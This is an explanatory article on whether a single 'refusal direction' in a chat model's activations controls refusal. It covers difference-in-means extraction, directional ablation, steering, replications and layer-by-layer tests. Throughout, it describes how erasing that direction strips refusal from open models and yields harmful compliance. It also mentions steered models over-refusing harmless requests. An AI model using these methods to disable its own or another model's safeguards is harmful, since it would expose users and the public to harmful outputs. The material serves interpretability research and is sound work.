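# Can one direction at one layer explain why a language model refuses or complies?

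## What a direction in a model's activations is, and what it could explain

Chat models are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and to decline some requests. A model refuses when it declines a request and complies when it does what the user asks. Developers want models to refuse harmful requests and comply with the rest, but models still comply with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Researchers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal.

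Explaining a model's refusals, rather than just counting them, requires examining its activations, the numbers it computes between request and answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that they could switch refusal off and on in 13 open chat models by changing activations along one line through the space of those numbers. How much of refusal this result explains depends on what "single direction" means, and the phrase covers at least three claims that need different evidence.

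### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current chat models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that all layers communicate through. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

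Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head takes something from the vectors at earlier positions and adds it to the vector at a later one. Feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs, work on one position at a time and pass the vector through two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. If x is the vector at some token position as it enters a layer, the vector that leaves the layer is

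x + a + m

where a is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its feed-forward block, computed from x + a. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores fix the probabilities for the next token.

Because components contribute to the stream by addition, a researcher can isolate one head or one block and intervene on it alone. The whole analysis in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) depends on this. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. A signal that a researcher can read at layer 20 may therefore have entered at layer 8.

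The individual numbers in the vector have no particular meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get the same outputs. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector of length one, written r̂, and an activation's coordinate along it is the dot product r̂ · x, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Researchers assume the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction, the coordinate measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and changing the coordinate changes behaviour accordingly. They treat it as a useful approximation with known exceptions, such as concepts that models spread over curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces. A related hypothesis is that models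 represent more concepts than they have dimensions. If so, the directions can only be nearly perpendicular, and an intervention on one will slightly disturb others.

The stream is a sum, so an activation's coordinate along r̂ at layer 20 equals the coordinate of the original token vector plus the coordinates of everything that heads and blocks have added since. The terms of this sum show which components moved the coordinate, but explaining why they moved it is harder because each component's output depends on the stream it takes as input.

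### Why researchers look just after the request

Before a chat model processes a user's request, software wraps the request in a chat template. The template typically adds a marker before the request to open the user's turn, and two markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. These markers are tokens like any others, and each has its own residual stream. The template tokens between the request and the answer are decision tokens, and researchers make most measurements of refusal at these tokens.

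Attention lets each position draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones, so the vector at the third word of a request cannot reflect the fourth. A vector can reflect the whole request only if it is at the request's last token or later. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies two such positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the template. The vector at the last template token also produces the first token of the answer, and refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Decision tokens are also identical from prompt to prompt, unlike the last words of requests, so any difference between two prompts at a decision token must come from the earlier text.

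Measurements at these positions capture the model's state before it has produced a word, so they miss a refusal that begins partway through an answer.

### Finding, erasing and adding a direction

The usual way to find a candidate direction is to subtract one average from another. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream at one layer and one decision token, and averages within each set. With μ for the harmful mean and ν for the harmless mean, the difference-in-means direction is

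r = μ − ν, scaled to length one: r̂ = r / ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. In a toy model with three numbers per activation, suppose harmful prompts average (3, 4, 3) and harmless prompts average (0, 0, 3). The difference is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

Each combination of layer and decision token gives a different candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five decision tokens yields 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues choose among them by testing how well each one suppresses refusal when they erase it and induces refusal when they add it, with little other change in behaviour.

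The subtraction captures whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts, which may be refusal but may equally be harm, danger or alarming vocabulary. Barez and colleagues describe a slightly different method, which contrasts prompts the model refuses with matched prompts it should answer. The two methods sort prompts the same way only if the model refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless ones. So calling the result a "refusal direction" is an interpretation.

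Directional ablation sets an activation's coordinate along the direction to zero and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

If x = (2, 1, 3) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the coordinate of x along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. Subtracting 2r̂ = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from x leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose coordinate along r̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The third number stays the same because r̂ has no component there.

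In a real model, researchers seldom subtract the direction just once, because the next layer can write it back in. Arditi and colleagues therefore repeat the subtraction at every layer and every token position, so that the residual stream never carries the direction. An experiment that ablates the direction at only one layer tests something different.

Zero is also less neutral than it looks. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) remark that a zero activation is nothing special, and they consider replacing an activation with an average slightly more principled. In the toy model, harmless prompts happen to have an average coordinate of zero, so ablation moves a harmful prompt to an ordinary harmless value. If the harmless average were 4, zero would be a value that rarely occurs in the model, and any change in behaviour would be harder to interpret.

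Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x′ = x + α r̂

The number α sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues add the full difference vector, so their α is the distance between the two means. They add it at all token positions, but only at the layer where they measured it. In the toy model α is 5, so x = (2, 1, 3) becomes (5, 5, 3), with a coordinate of 7. A variant overwrites the coordinate with its average on harmful prompts, which is 5 here, and the result is (3.8, 3.4, 3). Unlike adding, overwriting removes the differences between prompts along the direction.

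### Patching, features and similarity

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with others the model produced, whereas ablation replaces them with a fixed value. As Heimersheim and Nanda describe it, the researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites a chosen part with the saved values. The part can be a whole layer, one attention head, or a single coordinate. If the saved values come from a refused prompt and the model now refuses a request it would have answered, those values were enough to cause refusal in that context. If they come from an answered prompt and the model no longer refuses, the refusal depended on the values that were overwritten.

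A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once, without labelled prompts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which keeps most of them at zero. Each direction in the dictionary is called a sparse autoencoder feature. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text on which it is most active, so the name is again an interpretation. Reconstruction is imperfect, and Barez and colleagues warn that training can produce duplicated or collapsed features.

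Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for perpendicular, to −1 for opposite. For x = (2, 1, 3) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), it is 2.0 / 3.74, or about 0.53. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine similarity close to 0, so even a moderate value suggests that two directions are related. Directions with a low cosine similarity can still have related effects. Both can push the model toward refusal, and a change along one can cause a change along the other some layers later.

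### Control, mediation and location

The forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which preceded the 2024 paper, proposes that many kinds of harmful request lead to one intermediate feature, a bottleneck, and that the model refuses once this feature is in the residual stream. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should induce refusal. Confirming both predictions would not prove that there is a bottleneck, because mechanisms without one can produce the same results. The post states that it does not establish what the direction represents, how the model computes it from the request, or how it leads to the words of a refusal.

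The control claim is that changing one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off. Ablation and steering test this directly. The claim fails if the model still refuses harmful requests when the coordinate is held at zero throughout, or still answers harmless ones however much of the direction the researcher adds. It also fails if the intervention only makes the output incoherent, since gibberish doesn't count as compliance. If a random direction of the same size works just as well, the claim may be true, but the effect doesn't depend on the chosen direction.

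A direction that passes these tests is often called "necessary and sufficient" for refusal. Barez and colleagues define these terms strictly, so that a component is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. Steering meets a weaker standard than this kind of sufficiency, because the rest of the network keeps running and may contribute a good deal. Barez and colleagues use refusal as their example of the gap, noting that a direction that can steer refusal may not be the only representation of it, or a complete one.

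The mediation claim is that the model's own refusals pass through the direction when nobody intervenes. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought to deep language models. The method splits the effect of a change in input into an indirect effect, which travels through a chosen internal component, and a direct effect, which goes around it. For refusal, one would take a harmless request and a harmful counterpart. To isolate the indirect effect, one would run the harmless request with the coordinate raised to its harmful value. One would then run the harmful request with the coordinate held at its harmless value, which isolates the direct effect. If the model still refuses in this second run, something other than the direction is causing the refusal, which would count against the mediation claim. So would a class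 of ordinary refusals in which the coordinate is no higher than when the model complies.

A direction can control refusal when patched without mediating refusal in ordinary runs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how with a simple geometric argument, which also applies to refusal. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones, but no later component uses it. The second would cause refusal if it rose, but it stays at 0 on both kinds of prompt, so the model's ordinary refusals must come about by some other route. A researcher then patches the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), from a harmful run into a harmless one. The harmful and harmless activations have coordinates 0.71 and −0.71 along this direction, so the patch adds 1.41 times the direction to the harmless activation, changing it from (−1,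 0) to (0, 1). Because the second number is now 1, the model refuses through a pathway that is dormant in every ordinary run.

How much this threatens work on refusal is debatable. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion than the inner activations of feed-forward blocks, and they worry most about directions that researchers find by optimising for an effect on the output. A difference in means is safer because it is computed without such optimisation. In the two-number example, it would be (1, 0), which does nothing when patched. But choosing the most effective of 160 candidate directions is still a mild form of optimisation.

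Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, propose comparing the size of the steering vector with the size of the change that occurs naturally between two runs. If refusal ordinarily passes through a direction, then moving the coordinate along it by the usual gap between harmful and harmless prompts should have a visible effect. An effect that appears only at many times that gap is evidence that the direction can control refusal, and of little else. The paper's strictest test is whether later computation uses the edited value as the variable it supposedly represents, so that its effects change appropriately with context. That test is hard to apply to refusal, which has no known update rule to check against, but the size comparison doesn't need one.

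A failed ablation is weaker evidence against mediation than it may seem. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which normally play no part in a task but take over when something disrupts the usual ones. A model's everyday refusals could pass through one direction, and backup components could still produce refusals after a researcher removes it. In that case, the mediation claim would be true even though the control claim was false.

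The location claim is that the refusal mechanism sits at one layer. Neither of the two standard interventions provides evidence about it. Ablating a direction at every layer cannot single out one of them. Steering at one layer shows that a change there can alter whether the model refuses, but the computation that normally determines refusal may happen well before that layer. The layer number attached to a difference-in-means direction records where the researcher measured it. Shih and colleagues point out more generally that the number of dimensions a variable takes up doesn't show whether the computation using it sits in one place or is spread out. For example, a dozen layers could all write to one direction, or a single layer could hold the entire mechanism and need five directions for it.

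To test the location claim, researchers have to intervene on layers one at a time, and the outcome depends on how the layers combine. Suppose two layers each write enough to cause refusal by themselves. If researchers disable either one, the model still refuses, and if they restore either one in a run that would otherwise comply, refusal returns. If refusal needs both layers, disabling either one stops it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend running the test both ways for cases like these. They also warn that a patch can carry over the work of earlier layers. In a residual stream, values copied from layer 20 of a refused run already contain the work of layers 1 to 19, so refusal that returns after such a patch doesn't show that layer 20 produced it. The plainest evidence against the location claim would be a model that keeps refusing whichever single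 layer researchers disable. Refusals that depend on different layers for different requests would also count against it.

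## Adding and removing one direction: the experiment behind the claim

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues describe first looking for a refusal circuit, the set of attention heads and neurons that make a model refuse. Activation patching and similar methods gave them a rough outline of the circuit but little insight into how refusal works. They then studied features instead of components, which led them to the bottleneck hypothesis.

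If the hypothesis is right, a request for malware and a request for a forged medical record activate the same feature, though they share little vocabulary and the model may recognise them in different ways. The feature then keeps the model refusing for many tokens of its answer. The team suspected that the circuit search had found so little because refusal is a product of fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a chat model. Other research suggested that fine-tuning mostly nudges activations toward certain regions instead of building new circuits.

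### Choosing the direction

The experiment covered 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model processed 128 harmful prompts from public collections such as AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Subtracting the mean activation for the harmless prompts from the mean for the harmful ones gave one candidate vector for each layer and decision token.

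To pick one, they tried every candidate on a separate validation set. Generating and judging full answers for each would have been slow, so they used the probability P that the model's first token is one that typically opens a refusal, such as "I". Their score is

log(P / (1 − P))

which is positive if such an opening is more likely than not. The winner is the candidate whose ablation brings the score on harmful prompts lowest, subject to some conditions. Adding it to harmless prompts must push their average score above zero. Ablating it on harmless prompts must leave the next-token probabilities nearly unchanged, with a KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) below 0.1. It must also come from the first 80% of the layers. Close to the output, a direction may stand for little more than the word "I", and erasing it would suppress the wording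 of a refusal without touching whatever decides on one.

The forum version of the work chose the direction using ablation results alone. Adding that direction still induced refusal, which was an independent check because this effect had not been used to select the direction. The final rule partly selects for this effect, so the check is no longer fully independent.

The selected vector came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B, layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B, and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

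### Removing it, then adding it

For the ablation test, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories including fraud, malware and physical harm. They scored the answers in two ways. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock refusal phrase. The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier model from Meta, labels as free of harmful content. A model that stops using refusal phrases but writes something useless would have a low refusal score and a high safety score.

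Ablation lowered both scores across the 13 models. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. So at least 14 of the 100 answers contained no refusal phrase but were still classified as safe. Some of these may be evasive or vague, and Llama Guard may have misjudged others. Ablation therefore removed almost all refusal phrases and made harmful compliance common, but not universal.

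The addition test used 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca. Models that had answered nearly all of them began to refuse once the direction was added. Only the refusal score is informative here, because answering a harmless prompt is as safe as refusing it. The forum post gives two examples from Gemma 7B. Asked for five books on machine learning, the steered model refused because a list would be unethical. Asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that gamification is harmful and addictive. The second answer reads more like the model is treating the subject as dangerous than like it is simply blocked from answering, which is one reason to be careful with the name "refusal direction".

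The team found the addition result unsurprising. Zou and colleagues had already added a harmfulness direction to the model Vicuna 13B in 2023, though doing so raised refusal of harmless prompts by only 8 percentage points. The ablation result was more novel. Rimsky and colleagues, also in 2023, had steered a model away from refusal, which changed its multiple-choice answers but didn't stop it from refusing in open-ended responses.

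An intervention that broke the model would also stop it refusing, so the team checked general ability. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics mostly changed little. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell consistently. The team noted that some of these questions, such as those on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, are close to what models refuse. But part of the loss seems to come from the averaging method. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses optimisation instead and finds cones of refusal directions, reports smaller losses on TruthfulQA with its directions.

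Two later replications report exact refusal scores for both tests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) covers the first two models below, and Leung's *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* (2026) covers the third.

| Model | Harmful prompts: before → after ablation | Harmless prompts: before → after addition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 0.85 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 → 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.75 |
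| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.16 → 0.84 |

In all three models ablation is nearly complete, while addition leaves between a sixth and a third of harmless requests without a refusal.

Leung also repeated both tests with a random direction of the same length. Adding it left refusal of harmless prompts at 0.09, and ablating it left refusal of harmful prompts at 1.00. The addition comparison is a good one because both vectors change the activations by the same amount. The ablation comparison is weaker. Ablation removes an activation's component along a direction, so the direction's length has no effect, and in a space of more than a thousand dimensions the component along a random direction is usually small. Removing it changes the model little, so we would expect the model to keep refusing.

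A more demanding comparison uses a direction with a similar origin. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* takes a difference-in-means direction from the base model, the version before chat training, and applies it to the chat model. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating this direction left refusal at 0.87, and adding it raised refusal of harmless prompts only to 0.09, so the choice of direction matters a great deal. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, ablating the base model's direction cut refusal from 0.85 to 0.13, but adding it raised refusal only to 0.27. Ablating a direction can evidently be much more effective at stopping refusals than adding it is at causing them.

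### Read at one layer, erased at all of them

Arditi and colleagues add the vector only at the layer they extracted it from, but they remove it at every layer and every token, including the tokens the model generates in its answer.

Such a thorough ablation is good evidence for the control claim, but it leaves the location claim untested because it treats all layers alike.

The published experiment could give the same results whether refusal sits in one place in a model or in several. In a hypothetical model A, only layer 14 writes the direction, and layer 15 reads it and starts the refusal. In a hypothetical model B, layers 8, 14 and 20 all write it, and the layer after each one reads it and can start a refusal alone. Ablating the direction at every layer stops both models from refusing. Adding the vector at layer 14 makes both refuse a harmless request, because layer 15 reads it in either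 case. Ablating at layer 14 alone would separate them, since A would comply and B would still refuse.

Adding the vector at a single layer also does little to narrow down where it takes effect, since a change at layer 12 of 32 could act in any of the 20 layers above it.

A vector that separates harmful from harmless prompts at layer 12 may overlap with something quite different at layer 3 or layer 30, and ablating it at every layer removes that too. The KL condition limits such side effects, but only for harmless prompts and only for the next token.

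Researchers still use this design. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, ablates a direction after the embedding and after every layer, but adds it at only one layer, layer 16 in Phi-4-mini and layer 18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Others have begun to vary the design. *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized*, for example, also ablates each layer's own direction.

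### How well the results support a bottleneck

Some of the original evidence that refusal occupies a single dimension is weaker than it first appears. The forum post reports that harmful and harmless prompts separate along the first principal component of the activations, the line along which they vary most, and that beyond a certain layer this line matches the difference in means. The post treats this as strong evidence, but the difference between two averages is always a single vector, even if the harmful set pools ten kinds of harm that the model represents along ten directions. Leung makes this point about the replication, which fits one direction by construction.

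The behavioural tests are better evidence, especially together. Suppose a model has two separate triggers for refusal. Fraud raises the first number of an activation from 0 to 5, violence raises the second from 0 to 5, and the model refuses when either number exceeds a threshold. With equal numbers of fraud and violence prompts, the harmful mean is (2.5, 2.5) and the harmless mean is (0, 0). Ablating the direction from one mean to the other turns a fraud prompt's (5, 0) into (2.5, −2.5), which stops the refusal only if the threshold is at least 2.5. Adding the difference in means turns a harmless prompt's (0, 0) into (2.5, 2.5), which causes refusal only if the threshold is below 2.5. No threshold satisfies both conditions, so a model that passes both tests doesn't work this way.

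A model with separate triggers for refusing fraud and violence could also pass this test. If the directions for the two triggers overlap, their average lies fairly close to each. Removing that average can then take both triggers below the threshold, and adding it can push both above. A single bottleneck and a group of overlapping directions would therefore produce much the same results when researchers test only the average. To tell them apart, researchers have to look for other directions that change whether the model refuses, or compare one kind of refusal with another.

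### The system prompt

The original paper's clearest evidence that one direction does not fully explain refusal comes from system prompts, the text that software places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. Arditi and colleagues tested harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, on models permanently edited to give the same outputs as ablating the direction at every layer and token. The edited Llama-2 7B complied in 79.9% of cases without its default system prompt and 22.6% with it, while Qwen 7B's rate barely changed.

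The edited Llama-2 could not write to the direction with or without the system prompt, so whatever reduced its compliance when the prompt was present must have worked without the direction. The HarmBench classifier counts vague or useless answers as failures to comply, along with refusals. Even so, adding the system prompt lowered compliance by 57 percentage points, which is a large drop.

One possible explanation is that the model was following instructions. Llama-2's default prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful and unethical content, while Qwen's contains only an instruction to be a helpful assistant. A model without its usual trigger for refusing could still follow an instruction to decline, just as it could follow one to answer in French. However, the two models were trained differently, so this comparison alone cannot show that the wording of the prompt is responsible.

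Earlier research fits the idea of a second route to refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* cites 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that system prompts hardly affect the separation between harmful and harmless requests. The prompts shift activations along a different direction, and this shift affects refusal more directly. If Llama-2 works this way, ablating the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts would leave most of the system prompt's effect in place.

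The Llama-2 result in the original study is a counterexample to the control claim, because holding one coordinate at zero does not switch off refusal in that model with that system prompt. The result is less decisive about mediation. Even with the system prompt, the unedited model's refusals may pass through the direction, and the instruction-following route may take over only after the edit.

### The limits of the original study, and what came next

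Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof for such a direction, and they say their extraction method relies on heuristics and is probably not the best one. They also warn that the finding may not extend to models they did not test, especially larger or proprietary models and those trained by other methods. All 13 models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and none reasons at length before answering.

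Later work has confirmed the control effect in many models but disputes what it means. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* extends the finding to 14 languages, using a direction computed from English prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that ablation reduced refusal in all four reasoning models it tested. In one of them, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt cut refusals from 93.4% to 7.0%. But *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that ablating an end-of-prompt direction in the same model turned only 4% of refusals into coherent compliance. The two studies used different prompts and judged the answers differently, so even the control effect can depend on how researchers test for it.

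The dispute over meaning affects how researchers now describe the same two interventions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad and colleagues (2026) add and ablate difference-in-means directions much as the original study did. They present the results as a test of whether the directions are relevant to refusal, and state that they are not trying to establish causal mediation.

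## Intervening layer by layer: whether any one layer is needed

Suppose a model refuses whenever the input to layer 25 has a coordinate above 3 along the refusal direction. On a harmful request, layers 10 and 20 each add 4 units along that direction.

| Write removed | Coordinate at layer 25 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Refuses |
| Layer 10's | 4 | Refuses |
| Layer 20's | 4 | Refuses |
| Both | 0 | Complies |

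When either of two layers can produce refusal without the other, removing one layer's write at a time changes nothing. A researcher may then wrongly conclude that refusal doesn't depend on these layers, although together they produce all of it. Removing both writes and then restoring either one reveals the mistake, because refusal returns.

Directional ablation at a single layer can also mislead because it zeroes the running total, not just that layer's contribution. If a researcher zeroes the coordinate just after layer 10, layer 20 still adds 4 and the model refuses. Zeroing it just after layer 20 leaves nothing, so the model complies. Layer 20 therefore looks essential and layer 10 irrelevant, even though they contribute equally.

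Real models can produce the same pattern. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ablated a direction at every layer from a chosen one to the last. Refusal disappeared wherever they started, even when they ablated it only at the final layer. They take this as a sign that the direction is still present when the model reads out its answer. The result doesn't show that the final layer computes whether to refuse.

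The example leaves out that layers also react to one another. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes cases in a Llama model where one layer's contribution partly opposes the previous layer's. The cosine similarity in most of these cases is between −0.15 and −0.25, whereas contributions taken from different tokens average almost exactly 0. If layer 11 normally cancels one of the four units that layer 10 writes, removing layer 10's contribution lowers the total by only three. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews earlier studies of self-repair, in which dormant backup components can make up even more of the loss.

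Refusal can survive a single-layer ablation for several reasons. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that removing attention from one layer at a time left refusal close to its maximum at every layer except the input layer, but the paper did not test the feed-forward blocks.

### Ablating every layer but one

The July 2026 forum post *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized* tests for redundancy in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Its author computed a difference-in-means direction for each layer from 297 harmful prompts that the model had refused and 297 harmless ones. In a sweep over the layers, layer 12's direction had the strongest effect. The author then ran three ablations on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench.

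| Ablation | Success rate | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| The same, but leaving layer 12 alone | 98% | −0.96 |

An ablation counts as successful on a prompt if the answer contains none of a list of refusal keywords. This list overcounts refusals. It flagged 15 of 100 ordinary answers to harmless prompts, several because the model had pointed out that the user forgot to attach something. When the author read the remaining "refusals" under the first two ablations, all of them were compliant answers that happened to contain a word such as "illegal" or "cannot". By that reading, both ablations succeeded on every prompt, so their success rates can't show which one suppresses refusal more strongly.

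The refusal scores do differ: −3.67 when layer 12's direction is removed everywhere, and −0.98 when each layer's own direction is removed. If these are log-odds, as in the original study, the probability that the answer opens like a refusal is about 2.5% in the first case and 27% in the second. One plausible reason for the gap is that the directions from the earliest layers mostly reflect vocabulary, so removing them has little effect on refusal.

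Leaving layer 12 out of the ablation made no difference, which shows that researchers don't have to ablate at layer 12 to stop refusal. It does not show whether the model needs layer 12 to refuse, so it does not establish the post's conclusion that refusal is redundant across layers and no single layer is necessary. In the two-layer example, ablating everywhere except at layer 10 should leave layer 10's 4 units in place, and the model should still refuse. If layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B were redundant in this strong sense, able to cause refusal by itself, then sparing it should have preserved refusal, but it preserved none.

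The post's conclusion can be defended, but only in a way that makes the test uninformative. Layer 13 receives the running total, including whatever the spared layer 12 has added, and the ablation at layer 13 may erase that addition. Removing layer 13's direction leaves 1 − c² of what layer 12 wrote along its own direction, where c is the cosine similarity between the two directions. If layer 12 wrote 4 units and c is 0.9, only 0.76 units survive, too few to cause refusal in the example. If c is 0.4, about 3.4 units survive, which would be enough, but ablations at 19 more layers could reduce it further. When the directions are nearly parallel, skipping one layer therefore barely weakens the intervention.

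*Refusal Structure Across Models*, a separate project on small chat models, gives this objection some support. It found that the directions in Llama-3.1-8B are nearly identical from about layer 15 onward, so anything that survived layer 13 could meet more than a dozen near-copies of one direction in later layers. The evidence is less clear around layer 12. When the project ablated a single layer's direction throughout the model, the direction from layer 11 gave a mean compliance score of 0.57 and the one from layer 12 gave 0.30. That gap would be surprising if the two directions were almost the same. A better test would spare a whole block of neighbouring layers, so that the signal has time to act, or remove only what layer 12 itself writes.

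The same figures cast doubt on whether layer 12 is special. In *Refusal Structure Across Models*, the most effective direction came from layer 9, with a compliance score of 0.80, well ahead of layer 12. The project matched its harmful and harmless prompts so that they differed mainly in intent, and it used a language model to grade whether the answers actually complied. The forum post used unmatched prompts and counted keywords. Apparently, the choice of prompts and scoring method can change which layer scores highest, even within one model.

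Activation patching gives a third ranking. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse by three different methods, then patched one layer at a time using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, with two of the three methods, the effect on refusal was lowest at layer 12 and rose gradually after that. These models were trained differently from the chat model in the forum post, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The effects peaked in late layers in all three base models, but patching a late layer also carries over what earlier layers computed.

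### Where small models differ

*Refusal Structure Across Models* also compares how much a single direction affects refusal in different models. It computes a direction at every layer of each model and ablates each direction in turn throughout the network.

In Qwen-1.8B, the directions from early layers differ a good deal, but from about layer 14 onward the direction changes little. The best direction, from layer 15, produced roughly 90% compliance. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, each layer's direction resembles only those of nearby layers, and the best, from layer 9, produced 21% compliance. Ablating the directions from four layers together raised this only to 36%.

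Model size doesn't explain the difference. The best single direction scored 96% in Qwen3-1.7B, 15% in the larger Llama-3.2-3B, and 80% in Llama-3.1-8B. Training is a more likely cause, though the project did not test it. An automated judge rated each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, so small gaps between models mean little, but a gap between 96% and 15% is unlikely to come from judging errors.

A direction that is stable across layers isn't necessarily effective. In Llama-3.1-8B, the late layers have the most similar directions, but the most effective ones come from layers 9 and 11. The project's suggested explanation is that the model determines whether to refuse around layer 9 and then carries the result forward. That may be right, but ablating a direction at every layer can't show where the removal takes effect.

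In a forum discussion of the original study, one of its authors described ablating the direction in Qwen-1.8B from a chosen layer to the last, and varying the starting layer. Starting before about layer 14 added little, and starting after about layer 17 had little effect. Ablating only at layers 14 to 17 worked about as well as ablating at every layer. These are also the layers where the direction settles and where its most effective version comes from, which suggests that Qwen-1.8B uses the direction within a short stretch of the network.

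Even this is a band of four layers, and the number needed may vary. Another participant in the discussion, working with several Qwen models, found that ablating at one to three layers had only a minimal effect and that matching the full ablation took seven or more. In the models Lee and colleagues tested, unlike in Qwen-1.8B, refusal still depended on the direction at the final layer.

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compares model families by removing the main directions along which alignment training shifts a model's activations. Removing one direction in a narrow band of layers lowered refusal only from 0.97 to 0.85 in a Llama model and left it at 0.92 in a Qwen model, while in a Gemma model one direction was enough to stop most refusals. Removing twenty directions in a narrow band was enough in the other two models, lowering refusal to 0.10 in Llama and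 0.01 in Qwen.

### Steering at different depths

Adding or subtracting a direction at one layer is more local than ablating it everywhere, so its success can be plotted against depth. Billa (2026) did this in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers numbered from 0. At each layer, he computed the difference in means between the two sets and measured how well it separated them. At eight of the layers, he also subtracted the direction and recorded the change in the probability of a compliant answer.

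Subtracting the direction at layers 0, 1, 2 and 5 raised that probability by no more than 0.015, but the effect was large from layer 8 onward. Billa also compared full answers after steering. The model still refused after steering at layer 0, with sample answers identical to the originals, but complied after steering at layer 13.

Steering failed at the early layers even though the directions at layers 0 to 2 already separated harmful from harmless prompts with 65% to 88% accuracy. A change at layer 0 also passes through every later layer, so it could have taken effect at any of them. The early directions most likely pick up differences in wording that later layers don't use to determine refusal. Across the network, separation and steering effect rose together, with a correlation of 0.945, but both also increase with depth, and eight layers are too few to tell whether they are related apart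 from that.

Success at layer 13 is harder to interpret. Billa argues that steering works best when a direction, passed straight through the model's output matrix, favours the intended words. This close to the output, steering may act largely on the wording of the answer. The original study excluded the last fifth of the layers for that reason, and layer 13 of 16 falls just inside that range. The model did go on to comply in the sample answers, so the change went beyond the first word, but there are only a handful of samples.

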